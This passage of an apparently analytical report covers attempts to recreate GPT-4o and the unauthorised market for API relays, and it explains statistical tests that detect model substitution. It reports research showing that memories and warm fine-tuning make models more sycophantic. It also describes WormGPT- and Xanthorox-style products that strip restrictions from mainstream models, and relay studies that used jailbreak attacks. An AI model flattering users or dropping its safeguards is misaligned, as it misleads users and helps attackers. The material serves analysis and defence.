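Imported memories can therefore make a newer model more agreeable without any instruction to flatter, but the choice of model matters much more. With no added context, the rate of undeserved agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88% across models. Adding the profile raised this rate by 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 points for GPT-4o mini. A companion built by a wrapper from the same imported history would therefore behave very differently on these two models.

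The users in that experiment were synthetic. Jain and Park (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, used two weeks of real context from 38 people and also found that sycophancy rose most with memory profiles, including a 45% rise for Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) tested three popular memory systems and found that they can also increase sycophancy.

Personas have a less predictable effect. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) tested personas that varied in agreeableness on 13 open-weight models (ones anyone can download). More agreeable personas generally made the models more sycophantic, but in some models the link was absent or reversed. The *Hermes 4 Technical Report* (2025) describes a system prompt that told models not to be sycophantic. Most became less polite on the surface while their reasoning stayed the same, though Hermes 4 itself changed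 more deeply.

A persona can also conflict with what the newer model's developer wanted. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that OpenAI added guardrails to GPT-5.2 that discourage the kind of relationship people had with GPT-4o. If OpenAI trained some of these guardrails into the weights, a customer who asks Max for romance may get a gentle refusal in Max's voice.

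### What fine-tuning adds

Fine-tuning can copy a style more thoroughly. When Sun and colleagues trained two different base models on the same ChatGPT dialogues, their classifier's accuracy in telling the two apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, not far above the 50% expected by chance. They also trained two copies of one base model, each on a different model's replies, and the classifier could tell the copies apart 98.9% of the time. The training examples largely determined how the models wrote, which is good evidence that style transfers, but the researchers did not test whether anyone could tell the trained models from ChatGPT itself.

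Training a model to sound warmer can also make it less accurate. For *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher fine-tuned five models, including a GPT-4o snapshot, on real conversations in which the replies had been rewritten in a warmer style with the same content. The warm versions gave wrong answers 7.43 percentage points more often than the originals on average, and 11 points more often when users stated a false belief. Training on cold rewrites of the same conversations caused little or no loss of accuracy, so the warmth was probably responsible.

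In their 2025 preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher trained models on a small set of 1,617 conversations. They also put their warmth instructions in a system prompt for two of the models, which had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect.

The warm models refused a standard set of harmful requests about as often as the originals did. This is only one benchmark, and the warm models might still give in more easily to a determined user. But the result suggests that a company could give a newer model GPT-4o's warmth, and some of its sycophancy, without making it much more willing to help with something dangerous.

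A basic version of this takes little compute. *TINY_SCHILLER* (2026) trained a very small open-weight model to write like one character from Schiller's plays. The final training stage used 127 examples and took three minutes on a single consumer graphics card. Only three examples were left for evaluation, so the experiment is better evidence of how much compute the training needs than of how well the model imitates the character.

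Even unlimited training would not restore GPT-4o exactly. *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models* (2025) found that differences as small as the order of the training data leave recognisable patterns in a model's output. Roon, the OpenAI researcher who wanted GPT-4o gone, explains in The Decoder's *Why GPT-4o's "personality" can't be recreated* that a model's personality can shift with every training run, even on identical data. OpenAI itself would have to keep the old weights to be sure of getting the same model back.

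### OpenAI closes its fine-tuning service

OpenAI has let customers fine-tune some of its closed models through its API without receiving the weights, and Ibrahim and colleagues trained GPT-4o this way. OpenAI is now ending self-serve fine-tuning in stages. On 7 May 2026 it shut out organisations that had never fine-tuned a model. On 2 July it stopped accepting jobs from those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. Under its published schedule, everyone else has until 6 January 2027, although the Digital Matters list mentioned earlier gives the cutoff as 15 December 2026. A new wrapper therefore can't use this route to train a GPT-4o imitation, and an established one has until early January at the latest.

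Existing fine-tuned models retire with their base models. LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, stores its changes in a small add-on that doesn't work without the base model's weights. OpenAI holds those weights, so customers can't move their fine-tuned models elsewhere. If an operator had trained GPT-4.1 on saved GPT-4o chats, the imitation would disappear from OpenAI's API on 14 January 2027, the same day as GPT-4o's last snapshots. Azure retires fine-tuned models later than their base models, but it still retires them.

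An operator can download an open-weight model, train it on conversations with an older model and run it themselves, and no developer can set a shutdown date for that copy. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in February that some users were already trying to build their own version of GPT-4o on their computers, using the original model to help train it. The result depends on the open model's capability, and developers' contracts may forbid training on their models' outputs.

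### Products sold as unrestricted

Some sellers claim to offer a custom model with no restrictions but are selling access to a mainstream one. *Malla* (2024), a study of AI services for criminals, found that WolfGPT and Evil-GPT ran on Davinci-002 and Davinci-003, two older OpenAI models. In June 2025 Vitaly Simonovich of the security company Cato Networks traced two products sold under the name WormGPT to xAI's Grok and Mistral AI's Mixtral, both with altered instructions. According to CyberScoop's *Researchers say AI hacking tools sold online were powered by Grok, Mixtral*, such tools cost around €550 a year, or up to €5,000 for a private setup.

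Xanthorox is the best-documented case. Its seller charged $300 a month and claimed to run custom-built models on dedicated servers, without relying on Google, OpenAI or Anthropic. In *The Devil Reviews Xanthorox*, written for the security company Trend Micro, Sancho, Ciancaglini and Gariuolo concluded that it relied at least partly on a Gemini model running on Google's infrastructure. Most of the customisation they found removed restrictions and added a flirtatious persona. In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* confirmed that several commercial products, including Gemini, powered Xanthorox, and reported that Google had disabled the accounts it identified.

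Simonovich and the Trend Micro researchers relied partly on the products' descriptions of themselves, which are weak evidence because a model's output about its own identity can be wrong. Google's confirmation is much stronger evidence because Google runs Gemini.

In both investigations, these products generated malicious code that mainstream chatbots normally refuse to write, so the sellers had loosened the models' behaviour to some degree, but they were still subject to the developer's control. Xanthorox's seller threatened to close the accounts of customers who made phishing sites. Sancho and colleagues think operators of such services have to be careful, because the company running the model may notice what their users are doing.

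### Original, imitation or name only

A customer who pays for GPT-4o under any of these arrangements may get the original model, a convincing imitation or a different model sold under the same name. Until 14 January, a wrapper that calls one of OpenAI's remaining snapshots is selling the original, though an earlier version than many subscribers remember. In March 2025 OpenAI planned to release a dated snapshot with the improvements in ChatGPT's version of GPT-4o, but Wu notes that it never did.

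An imitation can be a reasonable product if the seller says it is an imitation. Max may still be good company on a newer model, and his user may care more about the tomatoes than about which model is running. Xanthorox is one of the products that offer only a name, because the independent model it advertised did not exist.

Customers often can't tell from advertising alone which of these they are getting. Lazarus Chat's *Lazarus AI Chat*, a product listing from around the time of GPT-4o's removal, promised "GPT-4o resurrected" and the "same model you loved", with full import of ChatGPT history. This could have been true, because OpenAI was still selling GPT-4o through its API. The listing could equally have described a newer model with a persona. The imported history would make the two harder to tell apart, since any model that brings up the right memories will seem familiar.

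## The unauthorised resale market

Xanthorox's seller hid a mainstream model behind an invented name, whereas relays usually advertise the mainstream model itself, often Claude, at a fraction of the official price. The largest part of this market appears to serve China, where neither Anthropic nor OpenAI officially offers its models. Developers there call relays "transfer stations".

### From supplier to buyer

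Many relays get their accounts from someone else. *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud* (Lenhard, 2026) describes a four-level supply chain. Merchants at the top sell accounts and the means of paying for them. Pool operators combine dozens or hundreds of accounts behind a single connection. Relays add a Chinese-language website, billing and customer support, and sell to developers, start-ups and software companies. Some relay customers are also resellers, who buy wholesale and repackage the access for individuals on the shopping site Taobao, according to *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (Qian, 2026).

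Lenhard found that many operators run both a pool and a relay, but Qian reports that almost nobody runs the whole chain. This makes the market hard to close. If a developer bans one pool, the relays it supplied can buy from another and keep their customers.

Unauthorised resellers get the access they sell in ways that range from breach of contract to theft. Some split a flat-rate subscription among several customers, because a monthly plan can include far more use than the same money buys at the API's per-token price. Others collect the promotional credits that developers and cloud platforms give to new customers. Okta, which sells software for managing logins, reported in August 2026 on a service that openly explained its low prices this way.

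Start-ups also sell credits they don't need. Google offers AI start-ups up to $350,000 in credits, and a small company may never use that much. Lenhard (2026), in *Who Are the Token Brokers?*, describes brokers who buy and resell these leftover credits. The broker he contacted offered a connection through its own server instead of a key, which makes it a relay as well. It told him that its account could handle $100,000 of use a day. Lenhard roughly estimates that the sites, forums and resellers he looked at were offering tens of millions in credits.

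The rest of the supply comes from fraud, including stolen API keys and accounts opened with stolen cards. Okta lists three recent thefts of AI access, which cost one organisation nearly $1 million, an AI testing organisation $600,000 in credits and a software architect $25,000. Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* analyses one batch of stolen login data, released on Telegram in August 2026, from 5,871 infected computers in 162 countries. Thieves use some stolen access themselves, so not all of it reaches a relay. Qian says it is difficult to verify how much of the relays' supply is stolen, and it is no easier for their customers.

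### Prices

| What is for sale | Discount from the official price | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Access through the ten cheapest of 49 relays | 94.1% to 97.8% | Median discounts that Lenhard calculated in June 2026 |
| Access through relays in general | 70% to 90% | Qian's desk research and informal conversations |
| Access through one service that Okta examined | 85% to 95% | The service's own website |
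| Unused credits on one marketplace | 30% to 80% | Sellers' listings that Lenhard saw in August 2026 |

One of Lenhard's examples contains a slip. A package on a price-comparison site offered $3,333 of official Anthropic credit for 425 yuan, which he describes as roughly 13 cents of use for each dollar spent. That would make the relay far more expensive than Anthropic. The 0.13 is the price, in yuan, of each dollar of use. At roughly seven yuan to the dollar, the buyer pays just under two cents per dollar of use, so the discount is close to the 97.8% at the top of his ranking.

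A customer's bill depends on how many tokens the relay counts as well as on these advertised prices. A 90% discount disappears if the relay bills for ten times as many tokens as the customer used. Some of the extra cost may not come from dishonest billing. Qian explains that a relay that keeps switching accounts loses the developer's discount on recently processed text, so the customer pays the full rate again for the same conversation.

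### Size

Markovic (2026), in *80,000 relay servers help users in China*, reports two counts from Team Cymru, a threat intelligence company. Its researchers confirmed 10,867 relay servers in eight days of scanning data, and the count later grew to more than 80,000. The larger figure appears to be a running total rather than another eight-day count, so the market did not necessarily grow sevenfold.

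Both figures count servers, and one business can run many of them. Some servers may not belong to businesses, since Qian reports that some Chinese developers have built their own relays to keep their prompts away from strangers. The scan may also have missed a large part of the market. More than 99% of the first 10,867 servers ran one of two related open-source programs, while Lenhard found that almost every relay he examined ran one of two other programs.

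Team Cymru also found that over eight days in late August, more than 4,000 internet addresses in China and Hong Kong sent about 14 terabytes to a group of 304 relays and received more than 7 terabytes back. Each address sent roughly 3.5 gigabytes on average, far more than a person could type. Coding tools could account for much of this traffic, because they send the earlier conversation and parts of the customer's code with each request. Several people may also share an address.

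Individual services can be small. Okta found two that had accidentally exposed their customer numbers. One had 881 users, 872 of them active, and the other had fewer than 1,000. The Information's *How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* reports that, according to an occupant of a Beijing office building, six of its roughly 30 tenants were selling access to Claude. But Lenhard argues that the busiest relays are not fringe operations, and points to the price-comparison sites and affiliate programmes that have developed around them.

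Chainalysis' *How Chinese AI Proxy Services Gain Access to U.S. Models* (2026) surveyed 100 services and found that 40% accepted cryptocurrency, mostly stablecoins, whose value follows an ordinary currency. Blockchain records show only some of the market's payments, because services also accept WeChat and Alipay.

All four companies behind these figures benefit commercially if the market seems large and alarming. Okta sells protection against fraudulent accounts, Team Cymru sells data on hostile networks, Chainalysis sells blockchain analysis, and Lenhard's company, Vectoral, works on token fraud. Lenhard's estimate of the credits on offer would be easy to exaggerate, unlike the advertised prices and exposed customer numbers. Nobody has published a reliable figure for the market's total revenue or number of customers.

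### Why people buy from relays

For many customers in China, a relay is the easiest way to use Claude. *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s Geolocation Restrictions* explains that they can generally reach ChatGPT with a virtual private network, a foreign phone number and an international payment method. Anthropic is stricter and bans accounts it suspects people in China control, and users complain of suspensions without warning. A relay's customer doesn't need an Anthropic account and can pay in yuan. If Anthropic bans an account in the relay's pool, the relay has to replace it, and the customer may not notice.

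Low prices also attract buyers. Qian describes Chinese laboratories, universities and hobbyists as short of capital, and coding agents use many tokens. But a discount isn't the only reason to buy, since some people pay a relay the official price or more. Of the 20 services that Wu and colleagues tested, nine charged about the same as the developer and one charged more. The researchers set out to recruit about ten services charging the official price or more, so their sample can't be used to estimate how common these are.

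Other customers benefit from being hard to identify. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a China-based studio that ran more than 20 dating apps and told users that the people on them were real. In two weeks of April 2026, the studio used Claude to run more than 4,700 personas, which talked to at least 25,000 people. The studio got access through Chinese resellers and rotated it among many accounts.

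The same report describes an account that had drafted a grant application for research on the virus family that includes smallpox. The account turned out to be a relay serving more than a dozen unrelated customers, who had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. One of them had produced the application in about an hour. Anthropic could read the text, but the account's other activity gave a misleading picture of who had written it. MITRE's *AI Service Proxies*, an entry in a catalogue of attack techniques, states more generally that such mixed traffic makes malicious activity difficult to detect.

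### Collecting outputs for distillation

Distillation means training one model on another's outputs, and developers routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models. The dispute is over companies that distil a competitor's model without permission. They need a very large number of answers, and a relay can spread their requests over thousands of accounts. Anthropic made three disclosures about this in 2026. Lawfare reports that the second was in a letter to American lawmakers.

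| Disclosure | Companies Anthropic named | Period | Fraudulent accounts | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax | Up to February | About 24,000 | Over 16 million |
| Letter to lawmakers | Operators affiliated with Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June | Over 25,000 | 28.8 million |
| September | Alibaba | May to July | Over 3,500 at the daily peak | Over 151 million |

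The last two periods overlap, so adding their totals could count some exchanges twice. If Anthropic counted the same way both times, at least 122 million of the 151 million exchanges took place after 5 June, an average of about 2.2 million a day. That average is consistent with the peak of nearly 3 million a day that Anthropic reports, but the later total may also include earlier traffic that Anthropic had missed when it wrote the letter.

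Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) shows that distillation is closely tied to the ordinary relay trade. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers. In September Anthropic added that some of the accounts Alibaba used had also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

Qian describes this market as a public trade whose customers include students, professors and office workers as well as Chinese laboratories. She thinks Anthropic and the White House have misread it as something much smaller, designed by a few of those laboratories to copy American models. Anthropic's own account of mixed traffic supports her description of the market's structure. But it doesn't show how much of the volume comes from the laboratories, and 151 million exchanges in three months is a lot for one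 customer.

Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses. It says it identified them from internet addresses, technical details of the requests and, in some cases, confirmation from other firms that saw the same activity. Team Cymru's evidence is weaker. It found 17 relays that had sent Anthropic's API 58 times as much data as they received, which could indicate large-scale automated querying. But ordinary coding tools also send more than they receive, since they may submit a whole project and get back a few changed lines. Team Cymru could not read the messages and did not claim to have confirmed distillation.

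*Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* reports two objections to Anthropic's complaint. Some critics called it hypocritical, because AI developers commonly train on copyrighted work, presuming this is fair use. Others saw it as an attempt to prompt regulation of Chinese competitors. Both objections may be fair comments on Anthropic's motives, but they don't give reason to doubt that the copying happened, or excuse stolen cards and keys.

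Demand from distillers may already be shrinking, though relays would still have their other customers. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) cites early evidence that new methods have cut the amount of data distillers collect by around 90 to 99%.

### What an operator can do with the messages

A relay's operator can keep whole conversations because messages pass through the relay in readable form. A programmer's conversations may include a company's unpublished code. Someone who uses a relay to talk to a companion like Max may be giving an unidentified seller a year of intimate conversations.

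Qian reports that several Chinese developers say cheap access is a way to attract customers and the saved conversations are the real source of profit. Records of a coding agent at work are valuable for training because they contain real problems, long chains of reasoning and solutions that a person has checked. She also found public datasets of Claude's reasoning whose origin is unclear. But she says it remains unverified whether relay operators systematically collect and sell conversations.

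Anthropic said in September that relay operators often save users' conversations without their knowledge or consent, and that laboratories buy these conversations from resellers. Anthropic can see the requests that reach Claude, but its traffic records alone could not prove a sale that took place outside its systems. Low prices don't prove one either, because an operator who gets an account's credits for much less than their face value can charge 5 to 15% of the official price and still make money without selling anyone's conversations.

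Even people who avoid relays can have their conversations passed on. Anthropic alleges that DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Moonshot fed their own users' conversations into Claude and trained on its answers. Many of these conversations came through routers popular in the United States and Europe, and they contained names, email addresses and company data belonging to hundreds of people. Anthropic also accuses Moonshot of serving Claude to people who had asked for its own model, Kimi, and keeping the exchanges for training. On this account, someone could choose a Chinese model through a legitimate router and still have their words sent to an American developer through fraudulent accounts.

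An operator can also change the traffic it relays. An altered reply could add a malicious package to a programmer's code or tell an agent to run a harmful command. Wu and colleagues checked 3,332 replies to harmless requests for code and setup instructions and confirmed no cases of such tampering. If the replies were independent, that result is still compatible with tampering in about one reply in 1,100, and an attacker might wait for a more valuable target than a test question. Wu and colleagues also cite an earlier study that found malicious edits when agents were working with tools and credentials.

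The researchers also found that four relays returned tool calls, which are requests for the customer's software to take an action, even though the team had disabled them. None did so when the team repeated the test 11 to 18 days later. Five relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official API did for identical requests. The team could check account balances at six services, and one of them charged the customer for the extra tokens. These tokens might come from hidden instructions that the relay added or from false accounting, and the customer can't tell which. Some relays also appear to substitute a cheaper model for the one the customer chose.

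The sample probably makes the market look better than it is. Wu and colleagues tested only services that had an English website and accepted a credit card or PayPal, which excluded cryptocurrency-only sellers and much of the Chinese market that Lenhard and Qian describe. Their definition of "relay" was also broad enough to include permitted services. They could not test whether a relay keeps messages, because an operator who stores everything can still return perfect answers.

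### Little sign of a trade in retired models

The published evidence suggests that relay customers mostly want new models. The two catalogues in Okta's August report listed recent versions of Claude, from Sonnet 4.6 to Opus 4.8, and one also offered a recent OpenAI coding model. Okta described none of these models as withdrawn. Chainalysis found that payments from wallets with suspected Chinese links rise in the days after an American developer launches a model, though it cannot confirm why. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

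This makes commercial sense. Programmers usually want the strongest model they can afford, as do laboratories collecting training data. People who miss GPT-4o want one old model, which they can get lawfully from OpenAI's API or a wrapper until 14 January. A relay could still attract them on price. Customers who talk to GPT-4o all evening cost a site like gpt4oll a lot, but they would be cheap to serve at a tenth of the official rate. Okta and Qian do not mention such customers in their accounts of the market.

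A relay is also no better than a wrapper at preserving a model, because it doesn't have the weights either. Its one possible advantage is access to an existing Azure customer's account, which it could use to sell a deprecated model to people who can no longer sign up for it.

Relays therefore matter much more to the usage-policy gap than to the retirement gap. They supply current models to people the developer has excluded, or would exclude if it knew who they were, and a ban closes the relay's account without stopping the person who broke the rules. For retired models, the greater risk is mislabelling, because a relay that still lists GPT-4o after 14 January may well be selling something else under that name.

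## Testing whether a reseller serves the model it names

A buyer cannot easily tell whether a relay's GPT-4o is really GPT-4o, because the relay controls the text, model name and token count it returns. Asking the model to identify itself doesn't prove anything, since a hidden system prompt can supply the answer. An auditor instead compares the relay's replies with replies from a source known to be genuine, called the reference, which is usually the developer's own API.

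The comparison is difficult even when a host serves the model it names. A model picks each token partly at random, so it can answer the same question differently every time. Hosts also choose how much randomness to allow (the temperature), whether to penalise repetition, and whether to add a system prompt. Some run a quantised copy, which stores the weights less precisely and costs less to serve. Any of these choices can change the text without a change of model, and hosts rarely document them. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) scanned 75 endpoints on OpenRouter, each being one model sold by one service. The number of input tokens didn't match the model's official format at 44% of them, in some cases because the host had added hidden instructions.

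### Comparing two sets of replies

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treated the problem as a two-sample test, a standard way to decide whether two sets of observations come from the same source. The procedure has five steps:

1. Send the same prompts, with the same settings, to the reference and to the suspect service, and collect several replies to each prompt from both.
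2. Score how similar any two replies to the same prompt are, for example by counting the positions at which they have the same token.
3. Combine the scores into one number, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which measures how far apart the two sets are.
4. For each prompt, mix the two sets of replies, deal them at random into two new sets of the original size, and calculate the MMD again. Repeat this about 1,000 times.
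5. Flag the service if the real MMD is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones.

If x and x′ are two reference replies, y and y′ are two suspect replies, k is the similarity score and E means the average, the formula is:

MMD = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2 × E[k(x, y)]

In a simple example, the only prompt is "Name a colour". The reference returns red 80% of the time and blue 20%, while the suspect returns each half the time. A matching pair of replies scores 1 and any other pair scores 0. Two reference replies match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, two suspect replies with probability 0.5, and one reply from each with probability 0.5. The MMD is 0.68 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.18. If the suspect had the same 80/20 split as the reference, all three probabilities would be 0.68 and the MMD would be zero.

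With a limited number of replies, the MMD is rarely zero even for identical models. A permutation test shuffles the labels to show how large the MMD gets by chance. If both sets came from the same model, the labels are arbitrary, so the real MMD should be similar in size to the shuffled ones.

A good test has a low false alarm rate and high power. The false alarm rate is the share of honest services it flags, which the 95% threshold in step 5 should hold to about 5%. Power is the share of dishonest services it catches. Gao and colleagues measured a median power of 77.4% against changes such as quantisation, using an average of ten replies per prompt. Complete swaps were easier to detect. In summer 2024 they tested 31 endpoints selling Meta's open-weight Llama models, spending less than $1 on each test, and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had published.

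The 11 hosts had not necessarily swapped the model. The test checks whether the text has the same distribution, and an honest host can fail it. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found large MMDs between copies of the same model even at a reputable host, and attributed the false results to differences in the software that runs the model.

### The CISPA audit

*Real Money, Fake Models*, a study of shadow APIs by Zhang and colleagues, provides the best-known figures on substitution. They searched the published code of papers from two 2024 conferences for addresses that replaced a developer's official API, then looked for the same addresses in other projects. They found 17 relays used in 187 academic papers, 116 of which had passed peer review. Fifteen of the relays' operators did not clearly identify themselves, and four relays had closed by the time of writing.

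Between September and December 2025 the team tested three popular relays, labelled A, E and H, with eight models on each. They checked these 24 endpoints with LLMmap, a fingerprinting tool that sends probing questions and finds the known model with the most similar answers. At 11 endpoints (45.83%), the closest match was not the advertised model. At three more (12.50%), the closest match was the advertised model, but the endpoint's answers were over 1.25 times as far from that model's stored profile as the official API's answers were.

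Accuracy sometimes fell sharply when models were accessed through the relays. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82% of a set of medical licensing questions correctly through Google's API, but averaged 36.95% through the three relays. Its accuracy on a legal reasoning task fell by 40 to 43 percentage points. On competition mathematics, accuracy through relay A fell by 40 points with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 38.89 points with DeepSeek-Reasoner. Most losses were smaller. Across the mathematics and science tests, the average loss was 9.81 points at A, 6.46 at H and 2.64 at E.

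Harmfulness scores through the relays were sometimes lower and sometimes higher than through the official APIs. Zhang and colleagues sent harmful requests disguised by four known attack techniques and had another model score the answers for harmfulness. Under one attack, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.90 through the official API and about 0.67 through the relays. Under a different attack, GPT-5-mini scored 0.02 officially and 0.04 through relay A, double but still very low. A lower score does not necessarily mean a safer model, since a weaker model may comply but give a less useful answer. Errors in either direction matter to researchers, because a safety study run through a relay may describe a different model from the one it names.

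The relays did not always undercut the developer:

| Relay and advertised model | Price compared with the official one | Closest match by fingerprint |
|---|---|---|
| A, Gemini 2.0 Flash | 7.1 to 7.25 times | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| A, GPT-5 | The same | GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model |
| H, GPT-4o mini | 1.09 times | Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model |

Across the 24 endpoints, price did not predict how much accuracy the buyer lost. But with only three relays in the sample, the audit could easily have missed a real relationship.

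### How much weight the 45.83% can bear

The team chose the three services for their popularity and range of models, and endpoints at one relay may share a supplier, so this figure doesn't measure the share of relays that cheat.

Some of the matches are also odd. Four of the 11 pointed to a newer or more expensive model than the one advertised, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini, which would not save a relay money. At A and E, the fingerprint of "GPT-5" matched GLM-4-9B, yet the served model scored only 2 to 8 points below the official score in competition mathematics. A model as small as GLM-4-9B is very unlikely to do so well. When Zhang and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B by itself, it scored 3.33% on the same problems. LLMmap may have detected a real difference at A and E but named the wrong cause.

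Estimates of LLMmap's reliability vary widely. Zhang's team measured a false alarm rate of 3% on six endpoints it had set up itself. At that rate, testing 24 endpoints would produce fewer than one false alarm. But *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that LLMmap misidentified 5 of 16 genuine models. At *KBF*'s error rate, seven or eight of the 11 failures could be false alarms. Fang's team was promoting a rival test and had adapted LLMmap for the comparison, so its figure may be too high.

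The strongest support for the CISPA result comes from a second test, in which Zhang's team ran Gao's two-sample test on answers to the mathematics problems. It flagged 10 of the 11 endpoints that had failed the fingerprint check and only one of the other 13. Random error is unlikely to make two such different methods agree so closely, so most of the 11 endpoints probably did behave differently from the official API. The cause may not have been a different model, since a hidden system prompt could also make an endpoint fail both tests.

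An endpoint could also pass the identity check and still perform badly. LLMmap recognised Gemini 2.5 Flash at all three relays, including on the endpoints that lost 47 points in medicine. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the relays served the real model but reduced how much it could reason before answering.

### Tests that tolerate hidden prompts

Later researchers have looked for behaviour that differs between models but stays the same when the instructions change. Knowledge-Boundary Fingerprinting (KBF) uses obscure facts. Every good model gives the correct boiling point of water, but few give a consistent answer for hexamethyldisilazane, an industrial chemical. GPT-5.4 reliably answers 126 °C. An auditor collects a few hundred answers that the model repeats consistently through the official API, even if they are wrong. The auditor then asks the official model again to measure how often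 its answers change, and flags a relay whose answers differ from the stored ones more often than that variation can explain.

Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, disagreed with its own stored answers 1.3% of the time. Allowing for uncertainty, the test assumes the true rate could be up to roughly 4.4%. A relay with 5.4% disagreement passed because that could still be chance, while relays with 13.4% and 43.8% failed.

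Fang and colleagues audited 28 endpoints on six platforms and flagged seven, two of them close to the threshold. Six of the seven were sold as Claude. Across all eleven platforms, they flagged 12 of 42 endpoints, ten of them sold as Claude Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6. Some platforms sold the same Claude model at two prices. The cheaper version of Opus failed on five of seven platforms, while the more expensive version failed on one of seven.

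AgentProv tests which tools a model chooses. An auditor gives the model an ordinary task, such as sending an email, and offers several tools that would all work, perhaps one each for Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo. Models have stable preferences among such tools. After 50 tries at each of 20 tasks, the auditor compares how often the reference and the suspect chose each tool, using the same MMD and shuffling as before. This works even when a service returns only the tool choice.

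The method distinguished nine OpenAI models from one another in all 36 pairings, and it accepted all nine when Wang and colleagues bought them through OpenRouter. It rejected GPT-4o mini when they instructed it to pass as GPT-4o, even in a version that included examples of GPT-4o's tool choices. This fits the earlier evidence that a persona doesn't change the underlying model's habits.

Both teams compared their tests with Gao's on genuine models running under added instructions. Fang's team got 29 false alarms in 30 trials from Gao's test and none from KBF. Wang's team got ten false alarms in 15 trials from Gao's test and one from AgentProv. Each team was evaluating its own test, so the rankings deserve some caution, but both teams found that an ordinary system prompt can cause Gao's test to flag an honest seller.

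Wu and colleagues used a simpler measure when they tested 20 relays in October 2026. For each of two models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, they chose 25 questions that the official model usually answered correctly and cheaper models often missed, then compared how many each relay and the official API got right. Seven of the ten relays with low prices differed from the official API on at least one model, against two of the ten that charged the official price or more. If price were irrelevant, a gap at least that large would still occur about 7% of the time, so the evidence for a link with price is suggestive but not conclusive. At the worst relay, the model sold as Claude Opus 5 got 40.9% right, while the official model got everything right.

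The team later retested 35 combinations of relay and model. Nine failed both times, five failed only the first time and two only the second. One relay that charged the official price matched GPT-6 Astra in the first round but trailed it by 24.8 points in the second, so a buyer who had tested it only in the first round would have approved it. Some of its replies stated that the 2025 Nobel Prize in Literature had not yet been awarded, while others to the same question were correct. Some requests may have been reaching an older model.

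| Test | What the auditor needs | Cost of one audit | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-sample test, from Gao and colleagues | Replies from the reference, new or saved | Under $1 | Occasional swaps; it can also accuse honest hosts that add instructions |
| KBF, from Fang and colleagues | Official API access to collect the answers | Up to $0.67 in their tests, plus the cost of collecting answers | Occasional swaps, and some upgrades to a stronger model |
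| AgentProv, from Wang and colleagues | A reference and a service that supports tools | Well under $1 for 1,000 requests | Swaps of half the traffic or less, in the two pairs tested |
| Question test, from Wu and colleagues | Fresh official answers and human marking | 135 requests to each side per model | Substitutes that know the same facts |

Researchers also disagree about what counts as the same model. Gao and colleagues treat quantisation as a change that a buyer would want to know about. Fang's team tried KBF on nine quantised services, and it passed all of them as the same model. The team presents this as a strength, but whether it is one depends on what the seller promised.

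### When a reseller swaps one reply in ten

A reseller trying to avoid detection would replace only some replies. Suppose each request has a 10% chance of going to a cheaper model, and a customer sends 200 requests. On average, 20 replies would come from the cheaper model, but the actual number would usually fall between 12 and 28.

Each of the 20 swapped replies is likely to look normal, because it comes back under the advertised name, is fluent, and is probably right on an ordinary question. Even a suspicious reply is weak evidence of a swap. If a type of mistake appears in 5% of the genuine model's replies and 30% of the substitute's, the customer would see it in about nine of the 180 genuine replies and about six of the 20 swapped ones, so a reply with the mistake is still more likely to be genuine. The only hint would be the total, 15 mistakes instead of the ten expected from an honest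 service, and a difference of five could easily be luck.

The two-sample test is poor at detecting partial swaps because the MMD shrinks with the square of the swapped share. In the colour example, a complete swap gave an MMD of 0.18. If the suspect API uses the substitute only 10% of the time, it returns "red" 77% of the time instead of 80%, and the MMD drops to 0.0018.

*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tests for individual replies that don't fit the advertised model. The auditor runs that model on their own computer and uses its probabilities to calculate how surprising each token in a reply is. They subtract the average surprise expected under those probabilities, add up the differences and divide the total by the normal spread to get a score for the reply. Before counting high scores, they choose the temperature that brings the whole batch's scores closest to zero. This removes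 much of the effect of an honest host's settings, which tend to shift all the replies together, but a substitute model's replies should still stand out. The auditor then counts the scores above 3 and flags the service if there are more than honest settings can explain.

For Qwen3.8-27B with replies of ordinary length, the test allowed up to five high scores in 200 replies, so it would catch a reseller who swapped 20 of them only if the batch had at least six. When the substitute was an older Qwen model from an outside host, the test caught the reseller 69% of the time with 200 requests and 93% with 400. It caught a 10% swap at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of substitute and setting. Its false alarm rate was below 7% at each of 26 honest endpoints. Gao's test, recalibrated to tolerate the same honest variation, caught none of the 10% swaps in the settings where the team compared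 the two tests.

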